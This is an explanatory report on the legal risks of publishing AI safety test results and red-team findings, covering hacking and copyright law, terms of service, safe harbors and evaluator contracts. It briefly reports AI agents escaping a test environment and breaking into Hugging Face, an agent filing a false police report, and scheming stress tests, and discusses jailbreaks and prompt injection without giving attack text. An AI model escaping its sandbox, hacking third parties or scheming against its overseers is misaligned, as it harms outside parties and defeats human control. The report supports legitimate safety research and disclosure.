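# Publishing AI safety test results and red-team findings: the legal risks and how to handle them

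## Who publishes AI safety findings, and where the law comes in

AI safety testing means finding out what an AI model will do that its makers or the public would not want it to do. Much of it is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system misbehave to find its weaknesses. The companies that build models (developers) do a lot of this testing, as do nonprofits, universities, newspapers, government institutes and people working alone with a paid account. Anyone whose test turns something up has to decide whether to publish the finding, how much of it, and when.

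Few laws directly address the decision to publish AI safety findings. Most of the legal risk comes from older rules about computer break-ins, copyright, contracts and libel, which courts have barely begun to apply to AI testing. A publisher's risk depends on what the finding is and who holds it.

### Kinds of finding

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety program MATS, emailed xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, about a jailbreak that worked for many kinds of harmful requests. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

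Dangerous-capability scores measure how good a model is at something harmful. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test from the nonprofit SecureBio, which OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists among the outside evaluations the company supports. Publishing such a score doesn't teach readers how to handle a virus, so these scores are usually the easiest kind of finding to publish.

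A stress test puts a model in an extreme or contrived situation to see what it does. The safety lab Apollo Research ran such tests on OpenAI's o1 model to see whether it would scheme, meaning covertly work against the people in charge of it. Readers can easily mistake such results for a description of how the model behaves with ordinary users.

Incident reports describe something that went wrong outside the test. One example is OpenAI's account of how, in July 2026, AI agents it was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

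### Who publishes, and what they have to fear

Developers publish the most, usually in system cards, the reports on a new model's tests and safeguards that some laws now require. Their main fear is that their own words will be used as evidence against them, and this happened soon after the Hugging Face break-in. On August 3 the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, accusing the company of running an experimental model "without reasonable controls or oversight". In late September a public interest law group sued OpenAI, as Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. In November four advocacy groups sued five developers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the OpenAI break-out, then covers other reported incidents,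 including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. These are all allegations so far.

The legal risk may also include criminal charges. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) points out that a prosecutor could call it reckless to have a highly capable model exploit software flaws with its safeguards switched off. No court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI system, rather than a person, did the breaking in. Reassuring statements about safety can also create legal risk. Neely (2026) notes in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* that eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI over what it told consumers about ChatGPT's safety.

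A developer worried that evidence could be used against it in court has a reason not to record its models' risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence", and they suspect that this partly explains why developers leave jailbreak reports unanswered. This is a guess about motive, and they more or less concede that an understaffed safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

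Contracted evaluators are outside organizations that test a model under an agreement with its developer, often before release. They sign nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what its evaluators publish. They worry about a claim for breach of contract or, probably more often, about losing access to the next model. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer with access like an employee's, as six people from the nonprofit METR now do at Anthropic. Their contracts can leave them freer to publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that such contracts include legal protections, because evaluators who feel at legal risk have an incentive to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions, which readers of the finished report could not detect.

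Academics, journalists and independent researchers mostly use ordinary accounts, and their first risk is losing them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that the terms of service of popular AI systems prohibited much of the research that had exposed those systems' flaws. They knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. The one case they describe is that of an artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced other people's work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation, which cost the artist hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions. For academics, losing access matters more than losing the money, because the same account often supports all of their other research.

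Outside testers can also be sizeable institutions. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the 2019 mosque massacre in New Zealand, tested 11 chatbots for their tendency to radicalize users. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed a team member about the results. A libel suit would do more harm to an organization like this than having its account closed.

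Employees know the most about a company's AI systems, but they risk their jobs by raising concerns. The OECD's *xAI Faces Lawsuit Over Unsafe AI Practices and Harmful Content Generation* (2026) summarizes a lawsuit that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, filed in California in 2026 against xAI and its parent, SpaceX. Kim alleges that xAI fired him for warning that Grok could foster discrimination and make weapons easier to obtain. He raised his concerns inside the company. An employee who made such concerns public would also have to consider their confidentiality agreement.

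Government institutes, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, face the least risk from lawsuits. OpenAI and Anthropic have given models to government researchers, who found a range of unknown vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The institutes depend on that cooperation, so they have a reason to be tactful. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority.

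### Where the law applies

The law can apply to a published finding at four points.

1. **How the tester obtained it.** Testing can break a law or a contract whatever the tester later writes. The two US statutes that come up most are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 law against hacking, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bars people from getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues think a developer could try either one against a tester, though they admit that the CFAA argument gets complicated when the "hack" is a cleverly worded prompt.
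2. **What the publisher promised.** An account holder has accepted terms of service, and evaluators and employees have signed nondisclosure agreements. People who report a jailbreak through a developer's bounty program may have given up more than they realize. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's bounty program for chemical, biological and nuclear jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose even the ones the company has already fixed, unless it consents.
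3. **What the report contains.** It may defame a company, give away a trade secret, expose somebody's personal data or reproduce material that is illegal to share. The videoconferencing startup MeetingTV sued Koi Security in March 2026 over a research report that tied its websites to a Chinese hacking operation. Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings* (2026) describes MeetingTV's allegation that the link was an AI hallucination. Koi's report was about network security and had nothing to do with AI safety, but a safety report that wrongly accused a company could draw the same kind of suit.
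4. **What others do with it.** Criminals can reuse a jailbreak, and plaintiffs can quote a test result. Governments can act on one as well. In June 2026 the US government cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model days after launch, over a jailbreak that Amazon had flagged. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), the security expert Alex Stamos says that the weakness did not seem unique to Anthropic's models. The administration meanwhile labeled a researcher whom Anthropic had brought in to assess the finding a "radical Democrat".

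A publisher can face legal risk at one of these points but not another. A developer can close a tester's account for violating the terms of service, even if the resulting report is true and harmless. A tester who had full permission to run the tests can still breach the contract by publishing a paragraph it forbids.

This report uses four legal terms repeatedly. Civil liability means that a person, company or government can sue the publisher and win money or a court order. Criminal liability means that the state can prosecute the publisher, who may be fined or imprisoned. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a judge can grant a temporary one before trial. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when each side can force the other, and outsiders, to hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

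Security researchers, who have been publishing flaws in other people's software for decades, have faced the first three. The online archive *Research Threats* has examples. In 2024 the city of Columbus, Ohio, sued a researcher for damages and got a restraining order against him after he told reporters how much personal data hackers had stolen from the city. A German court fined a programmer 3,000 euros for unauthorized access after he found a vulnerability in a company's software. He said he had opened a program file in a text editor and read the database password in plain text. In 2013 Volkswagen got an injunction from the High Court in London against Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham, who had found a way to start its luxury cars, and his paper came out two years late.

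Critics of AI developers have already faced discovery, and a group may have to search its files for a developer's lawyers even if no one has sued it. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, reported that in August 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode, an AI safety nonprofit, and on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, who accused the company of intimidation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the subpoenas were part of the company's litigation with Elon Musk and that OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* adds that a second watchdog group, The Midas Project, received a nearly identical demand, which covered its communications with journalists.

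### What is on record, and what people fear

Nobody appears to have sued or prosecuted an AI safety researcher for publishing a finding. The best evidence is the *Research Threats* archive, which in July 2026 listed 75 confirmed legal threats against security researchers going back to 2000, none of them about an AI model. But it could be missing cases, because it depends on people reporting incidents, and a threatening letter that works may never become public.

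A few cases come close. Microsoft sued people who got around the safeguards of AI services, and its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four of them. Its amended complaint relies on the CFAA and the DMCA, the same two statutes that worry researchers. But Microsoft accuses the defendants of breaking in with stolen customer credentials and reselling the access, which makes its case far easier than one against a tester who pays for an account. As Longpre and colleagues note, OpenAI has argued in court that the New York Times' probing of its model amounted to hacking, but it did so as a defense, to try to get the newspaper's copyright suit dismissed.

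A newer worry is that testing itself could get a red-teamer reported to the police. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, a Florida woman faced a felony charge in October 2026 after she told Anthropic's chatbot Claude about violent ideas and the company reported her. Red-teamers routinely type violent things into chatbots, often in character. No tester is known to have been reported or charged this way, but it is unclear whether a developer's reviewers could always recognize a test.

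The only consequences on record for AI researchers are suspended accounts, but fear of something worse is widespread and changes what people do. In informal conversations with other testers, Longpre and colleagues heard of researchers who chose tamer attacks to study or showed their results only to close contacts. They call this an imperfect sample because it leaves out people who were too afraid to start.

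The available numbers come from security research. Dissent Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed 112 security researchers and journalists for *Under Pressure*. The respondents volunteered, so they do not represent the whole field. Of these, 69% said that someone had threatened them or their employer with legal action. Among those threatened, 8% (about six people) reported an actual lawsuit, and 63% changed nothing in their work. But 44% of all respondents, including some who had never been threatened, said that fear of threats had affected what they researched or reported.

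If AI follows the same pattern, a tester with an ordinary account is much more likely to be banned than sued. But developers' past behavior gives the tester no legal rights, and a developer could change its approach at any time.

### An invented example

To see how the rules apply, suppose a researcher pays for ordinary accounts with three AI developers. She discovers a prompt pattern, a particular way of wording a request, that gets dangerous chemical advice out of all three companies' models. On the first model, it works in 34 of 50 tries.

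She never asked for permission. Her only contracts with the developers are the terms of service she clicked through, which probably prohibit what she did. She has the prompts, the models' full answers and her counts on her laptop. The answers contain chemistry that nobody should post online, and any reader could use the pattern to get more of it.

In one real case, in 2025, Cullen wrote up two jailbreaks for the CERT Coordination Center, a US clearinghouse for software flaws. Two members of the public had already reported them, and several developers had been notified. One of those developers, DeepSeek, replied that the report described a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not a flaw in the system's architecture. The invented researcher, who wants to publish but has not told anyone yet, might well get the same answer.

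## Checking that the testing was lawful

A published finding normally explains how the tester got it, and a prosecutor or a developer's lawyer can use that explanation as evidence. The hypothetical researcher should therefore work out whether her tests were legal before she writes anything up. If she is in the United States and used ordinary accounts of her own, jailbreaking a chatbot is probably not a federal crime, though it very likely breaks a contract. The risk rises sharply if she continues after the developer tells her to stop.

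### What the hacking law forbids

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or to exceed "authorized access", and obtain information that way. The Act covers practically every computer on the internet. Penalties range from a fine to ten years in prison, and anyone who suffers "damage" or "loss" from a violation can sue. Lower courts disagreed for years about what it means to exceed authorized access, until the Supreme Court settled most of that disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

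Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a license plate in a police database for money. His login was valid, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorized access, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that people exceed their authorized access only when they have permission to use a computer and then take information from parts of it that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. Van Buren had access to the license-plate records, so his improper reason for opening them didn't matter. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry," meaning that a person either can or cannot go in. It added that the government's broader reading would make millions of people criminals, including anyone who uses a pseudonym on Facebook.

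The hypothetical researcher has permission to use all three chatbots because she pays for her accounts. To show a violation, a developer would have to argue that a model's safety training is a barrier to access and that the dangerous answer lies behind it. That seems weak, because the model composes its answer on the spot rather than retrieving it from a restricted file. The argument is stronger if a tester extracts stored text, such as the system prompt (the hidden instructions a company gives a model before each conversation), and strongest if the test exposes other customers' conversations.

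In a footnote to *Van Buren*, the justices declined to decide whether a contract can close a gate or only a technical barrier can. If a contract can, a developer could shut out every red-teamer with a line in its terms of service. A federal trial court in Washington had already ruled on a similar question in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020). Academics wanted to open fake accounts on hiring websites to test them for discrimination, and they feared prosecution for breaking the sites' terms. The judge held that breaking a public website's terms is not a CFAA crime, then dismissed the case as moot. The academics' method resembled testing a chatbot for bias, so this is the most encouraging precedent for AI testers, though other courts don't have to follow it.

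In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the data company hiQ used software to copy public LinkedIn profiles and wanted to continue after LinkedIn told it to stop. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled at a preliminary stage that this was probably not access without authorization, because anyone could open the pages without a password. The ruling helps people who test a chatbot that anyone can use without logging in, but most testers log in. Even so, the trial court found later that year that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment against it.

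### After the developer says stop

Courts have been tougher about services that require a password. Power Ventures logged in to Facebook with passwords that users had willingly shared, and continued after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could revoke the company's access even if users consented, and that logging in after the letter violated the CFAA, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. The court also said that violating a website's terms of use is not enough by itself for liability. A tester who violates only the terms of service is therefore probably safe from the CFAA, but may be liable if they continue after receiving a cease-and-desist letter.

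An account suspension is harder to judge, because an automated notice that an account is closed may not make it clear that the user can't open another. The law is unsettled on whether opening a new account after such a notice counts as unauthorized access, so a tester who plans to publish under her own name would be unwise to open one.

### What federal prosecutors say they won't charge

The Justice Department used to keep more discretion to prosecute people for breaching terms of service. In *Sandvig*, according to the Supreme Court's summary, its testimony indicated that it could prosecute breaches that caused trivial harm. By the time of *Van Buren*, its policy was that such a prosecution "may not be warranted". The current policy is in the Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, a section of its manual for prosecutors last updated in May 2022. It bars prosecutors from charging someone with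 exceeding authorized access solely for violating the terms of a web service that, like most chatbots, lets the general public register, free or paid, without human approval.

For such a charge, code or configuration must divide the computer into areas, and the defendant must have knowingly entered an area that was entirely off limits. The manual's example is someone with an account on a shared service who gets into another person's account. A contract that only sets conditions on how people use an area they can already enter isn't enough.

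The policy also says that prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows "good-faith security research". To qualify, the researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability". She must do it in a way designed to avoid harm to anyone. And she must use what she learns primarily to make that kind of device or service, or the people who use it, safer or more secure. Looking for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify.

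Many AI tests fit this definition badly. A test might check whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice than men, or whether it encourages a teenager to starve herself. A bad result would reveal a serious flaw, but not obviously a security flaw, because nobody has broken into anything and the software may be running as its makers built it. Geiger and Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, give discrimination, inaccuracy, toxicity and synthetic intimate images as examples of problems that existing protections may miss. Finding a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to help with chemical weapons more plausibly counts as security research, because the jailbreak defeats a safeguard. Even then, a developer might disagree, as DeepSeek's reply to the CERT Coordination Center showed.

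A bias tester who stays inside her own account doesn't need the exception for security research, because she has done nothing chargeable under the rest of the policy. The gap would matter if she kept testing after receiving a letter telling her to stop, or if she got into someone else's data while testing for bias. In those cases, a security researcher could point to the exception, but she might not be able to.

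Once a company has expressly withdrawn permission, for example in a clear letter that the recipient understood, the Department treats any later access as unauthorized. The policy contains no exception for public web pages, and the law firm Proskauer noted that its wording was not entirely consistent with *hiQ*. Prosecutors can also use a technical barrier that failed to keep the defendant out as evidence that she knew she lacked authorization. If a court ever accepted that a chatbot's safety filter is a gate, her own record of the refusals she got around would help the prosecution.

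None of this gives a tester any rights. The manual states that nobody can rely on it in court against the government, and the Department can rewrite it at any time. It doesn't bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own states' computer crime laws, or companies that want to sue. Geiger and Chopra wrote after the 2024 copyright ruling that the Department was exploring protections for people who disclose AI flaws, but the manual's definition is still about security flaws.

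### When the test involves an agent

Testing AI agents, which can browse websites and take actions for their users, raises a separate question because the test may reach computers that belong to neither the tester nor the developer. The best guide is the Ninth Circuit's August 4, 2026 ruling in Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. In March, a trial judge had ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's site.

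The appeals court threw out the order. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user is the one accessing Amazon. It mattered that the assistant sends screenshots from the user's machine to Perplexity, which sends back instructions, and that Perplexity's own servers never communicate with Amazon's. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court left open whether a company might be liable for an agent with more autonomy or a more direct connection.

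This is better news for companies that make agents than for people who test them. If the user is the one who accesses the site, then a red-teamer who tells an agent to attack a live website has probably accessed it herself. The judges read the statute narrowly partly because they worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal charges, but they also said that Amazon could still regulate users through its terms of service. In comments printed with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring CFAA claims against the users, and doesn't find a clear answer. A tester can avoid the problem by building a mock website and testing the agent there.

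### The company that called prompting a cyberattack

OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot for doctors, has come closest to getting a court to decide whether prompting a chatbot can count as hacking. In February 2025 it sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, and Pathway's chief medical officer, Louis Mullie, in federal court in Massachusetts. It accused them of violating the CFAA and the DMCA, stealing trade secrets, breaching a contract and competing unfairly. The complaint alleged dozens of "prompt injection" attacks, inputs written to make the chatbot reveal how it worked. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reports a further allegation that Pathway gained access by impersonating a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida. OpenEvidence's lead lawyer, quoted in *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*, called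 prompt injection one of the "most dangerous forms of cyberattack" against AI systems.

Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) is one side's brief, but a safety tester threatened with the same claims could borrow much of it. By Pathway's account, the case came down to one 15-minute chat that Mullie had under his own name, in which the chatbot kept replying that his questions were outside its scope. Pathway's lawyers argued that:

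- the website was open to the public without a login, so under *hiQ* the CFAA didn't apply;
- Mullie obtained nothing, and the statute requires the defendant to obtain information;
- the $5,000 that OpenEvidence said it had spent on blocking Pathway's accounts was not the kind of loss the CFAA covers;
- unregistered visitors never clicked to accept the terms of use, so there was no contract to break.

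They also pointed out that one of OpenEvidence's own engineers had opened a Pathway account while posing as a doctor.

Some of these arguments would not help a typical red-teamer, because she has an account, clicked to accept the terms, and obtained something if her jailbreak worked. The argument about loss could help her more. A company that sues under this part of the CFAA must show at least $5,000 of loss within a year, and the Supreme Court wrote in *Van Buren* that the statute's definitions focus on technological harms such as corrupted files. A jailbreak normally corrupts nothing. But the statutory definition of loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offense, and a developer could try to count the hours its engineers spent investigating.

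The court never reached a final answer because OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case in October 2025, after Doximity, another company it was suing, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reported that OpenEvidence dropped the claims without prejudice, meaning it could bring them again, and planned to pursue them in the Doximity suit. OpenEvidence settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, that autumn, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). Hughes's *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (2026) reported that the Doximity dispute also settled, a year later. All three defendants were business competitors accused of stealing secrets, so they are poor comparisons for a university researcher. But any developer's lawyers could still use the complaint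 as a template.

### Copyright law's rule against breaking locks

Section 1201 of the DMCA bans getting around technical locks on copyrighted works and distributing tools for breaking them, and it can apply to software. Congress had digital locks such as encryption and passwords in mind. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, grants temporary exemptions, including one for security research. In the round that ended in October 2024, AI researchers asked for their own exemption.

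The Librarian refused because the Copyright Office had concluded that several common techniques don't violate section 1201. Geiger and Chopra, writers at the Center for Cybersecurity Policy whose allies had asked for that clarification, list three: using jailbreak prompts or prompt injection to get past a model's guardrails, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. A tester who receives a section 1201 threat over any of these can now cite an official document in reply.

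She shouldn't rely on it too heavily, though. The Copyright Office was interpreting only one statute, and opening a new account after a ban could still cause trouble under the CFAA. A court could also disagree with the Office, although the one related ruling so far is consistent with its view. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York hearing copyright suits against OpenAI decided that ignoring a website's robots.txt file, which asks automated programs to keep out, is not circumvention (Sookman, 2025).

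Bypassing an actual technical protection, such as encryption, is still risky. Someone who decrypts a phone app to study its content filter may be covered by the security exemption if she is looking for a security hole, but may not be if she is looking for racial bias. The Justice Department took its definition of good-faith security research from the Copyright Office's 2021 recommendation, so the department's rules and the copyright rules leave out the same people.

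The next round of exemptions should conclude around October 2027. In the last round, petitions for new exemptions were due more than a year before the decision, and the public submitted comments over the following winter and spring. If the next round follows the same schedule, the deadline for new petitions has already passed, and researchers who want to influence the outcome should be preparing comments now.

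### Breaking the terms of service

A breach of the terms can lead to a ban, a lawsuit for breach of contract, or both. The developer can ban a user at no cost and without going to court. To win a contract case, it generally has to show that the user accepted the terms, broke them and caused harm, and the harm from a few hundred prompts is hard to value in money. That may be part of why developers have closed accounts but not sued. But a company could still sue without expecting to win, just to make a tester's life difficult.

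Longpre and colleagues criticized the restrictive terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney in March 2024, but their summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes differences between companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta paid for reports of security flaws and gave the people who found them some legal protection, but only for traditional problems such as unauthorized account access. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which weakened any protection they offered. Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing" and adversarial attacks if the tester disclosed flaws properly, but did not explicitly promise not to sue. OpenAI went furthest, extending its protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the paper, though it was unclear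 what those phrases covered.

The wording still differed in 2025. Anthropic's usage policy forbade jailbreaking without the company's prior authorization. OpenAI's terms forbade users to bypass its safety measures. Google's policy forbade getting around safety filters, though the company might make exceptions for scientific or educational work. Developers revise these documents often, so a tester should save a dated copy of the version in force on the day of each test, which is the version a court would look at.

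### Promises not to sue or ban researchers

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers voluntarily offer two safe harbors. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research if the researcher follows its vulnerability disclosure policy. Under the technical safe harbor, it would also promise not to suspend or throttle the researcher's account. Both would cover tests for any output the terms prohibit, including bias and harmful advice, so they would fill the gap in the Justice Department's policy.

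The legal promise is the easier one to keep because, if a dispute arises, the company or a court can review whether the researcher met the conditions. A criminal therefore gains little by claiming to be a researcher. But a researcher may not know for certain that she is protected until after the dispute has started.

Accounts are harder, because an automated system has to decide within hours or minutes whether to block someone asking about nerve agents, and a good-faith tester's prompts can look just like those of someone who means harm. Under the proposal, a company could let trusted universities or nonprofits approve researchers' accounts in advance, or give suspended researchers a proper appeal. Approval by outsiders would also reduce favoritism. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its access programs,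 and that applicants without connections sometimes heard nothing.

A company can't waive criminal law or stop a prosecutor from bringing a case, but its permission matters a great deal under the CFAA, because the crime depends on a lack of authorization and the company decides what to authorize. A tester with a written statement that her research is authorized has a strong defense against a hacking charge. The statement wouldn't protect her if she generated images that are illegal to possess, or if her test reached another company's servers.

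Developers have been slow to adopt safe harbors for AI safety research. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (June 2024) complained that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but that AI safety research has no equivalent. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. IBM (2025) published a safe harbor policy the same year, but it uses the old definition, protecting research into a "security flaw or vulnerability".

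The most direct attempt to fix this came from HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programs for other firms. On January 20, 2026, it launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of promises that its customers can adopt. Those that do agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, not to take legal action over it, and to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). They also agree to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorized work. CyberScoop describes the framework as an effort to extend protections like the Justice Department's to fields such as AI safety and the study of unintended outputs.

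On paper, this covers most of the 2024 proposal's legal requests, but it protects a tester only on systems that an adopting organization owns or controls. A company can adopt it without including its main chatbot. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a help page for customers, says that adoption doesn't change which systems a program covers. Adopting programs display a badge on their HackerOne page, so a tester can check in a minute whether a developer has signed up. She also has to read the list of covered systems, which is more important but takes longer.

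### Researchers in the UK and the EU

British law, as written, gives researchers less protection. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access a crime and includes no defense for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at adding one.

The rules differ among EU countries. Since 2023, Belgium has protected people who look for vulnerabilities, provided that they report what they find to the national cybersecurity center. But they need the center's consent before they publish, which is a serious restriction for someone whose aim is to publish. Portugal created an exemption in December 2025 for researchers who don't seek to profit and who report flaws immediately. Germany's justice ministry drafted something similar in 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed before it became law. The fine on the programmer who found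 a database password shows what can happen without such an exemption. All of these measures are about computer security, so someone testing for bias would have as much trouble qualifying under them as under the American policy.

### A checklist for the invented researcher

1. *Whose accounts did she use?* Her own, and she paid for them. She should search her saved outputs for anything that looks like another customer's data. If she finds some, she should stop and get legal advice before she does anything else with it.
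2. *Has a developer told her to stop?* Not yet, since none of them knows. If a letter arrives after she reports the jailbreak, she should do no more testing on that company's model. The letter wouldn't make her earlier tests unauthorized.
3. *Did she break a lock?* No. She typed prompts, and the Copyright Office doesn't regard that as circumvention.
4. *Did her tests reach anyone else's computers?* No. The models only produced text.
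5. *What did she agree to?* She should save all three sets of terms as they stood when she ran the tests. She has probably broken them and could lose the accounts, so she should export any unrelated work before she contacts the developers.
6. *Does any of the three offer a safe harbor?* She should check that it covers chatbot answers as well as security holes, and whether it applies to tests she has already run. She should also look for limits on publication before she submits anything through a developer's program.
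7. *Where was she when she ran the tests?* If the answer is London or Berlin, the Justice Department's policy won't protect her from local prosecutors, and she needs a lawyer who knows the local hacking law.

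## Securing the right to publish

A tester who breaks no law may still have signed away the right to publish. The invented researcher has promised fairly little, because her only contracts are three sets of terms of service. An evaluator who works with a developer usually signs a much longer agreement, which US courts will generally enforce. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers named a source after promising him anonymity, and the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment didn't stop him from suing them. An evaluator that publishes in breach of contract can expect much the same result, so it should settle the publication terms before it signs, while it can still refuse the agreement.

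### The clauses that matter

A confidentiality clause forbids the evaluator from revealing what it learns from the developer. It protects customers' data, security details and unreleased products, and few developers would give an outsider access without one. The risk is that the contract defines confidential information so broadly that it includes the evaluator's own results. A well-drafted contract excludes the evaluator's findings and opinions, along with anything already public.

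Even a fair confidentiality clause can limit what people say well beyond the report itself. METR, which tests models for most of the large developers, tells its staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. They should also avoid sweeping remarks, such as saying that no lab is close to being able to do a certain task, and they call unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda". These precautions against leaks are sensible, but they restrict what some of the people who know most about the models can say in public.

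Prior review lets the developer check a draft for factual errors and accidental leaks before publication, but it also gives the developer time to lobby for softer wording. An evaluator can limit the lobbying by setting a deadline for the review and keeping the final decision on all changes except redactions.

A veto is much harder to justify, because it lets a developer bury a bad result. Anthropic had a veto over METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers part of its August 2026 risk report. It could also redact any part of the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments. But a veto can influence a report even if nobody uses it, because the evaluator knows while writing that the developer may block an unwelcome draft.

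Delay clauses give the developer time to fix a problem before criminals read about it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI included time for fixes in the principles it published for outside assessors in September. A delay makes sense for a jailbreak that the developer can feasibly fix, but less sense for a model's tendency to flatter its users, which no quick patch will fix. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, makes a similar distinction in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It gives developers advance notice of serious security flaws but puts most behavioral flaws in a separate category. A delay with no end date amounts to a veto, so the contract should set a date after which the evaluator can publish without further consent.

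Redaction rights let a developer remove a dangerous or valuable detail without suppressing the whole report. They work best when the contract lists what the developer can remove, such as customer data or working attack methods. If the developer can remove anything non-public, it may remove all the evidence for the report's conclusions, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public.

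Evaluators should insist on the right to comment on redactions, because without it readers can't tell whether the developer removed anything from a report. The developer can grant this right without revealing any secrets. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it "meta-transparency", meaning that the evaluator can publicly explain the conditions it worked under and how they limit its conclusions.

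Finally, a withdrawal clause lets either side leave. A developer may have good reasons to stop, such as a security scare, and being able to leave makes it easier to agree to an experiment. But if a company can withdraw in secret, it can wait for the results and leave if it dislikes them. The simplest remedy is to announce the project before the work starts. Transluce and Apollo both did this with OpenAI in November 2026, so people will ask why if either report fails to appear.

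### How the terms have changed

METR's agreements show how quickly evaluators have gained more freedom to publish. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. Sato, of METR's technical staff, later listed what METR had redacted: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He said that none of the redactions affected the conclusions, and that such a review was reasonable for a report not intended as formal oversight.

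In spring 2026, METR investigated whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and a lot of non-public information about how they used and monitored the models. METR wrote each company a private report and then published a public one in May. The public report ran to more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate its agreements with the companies.

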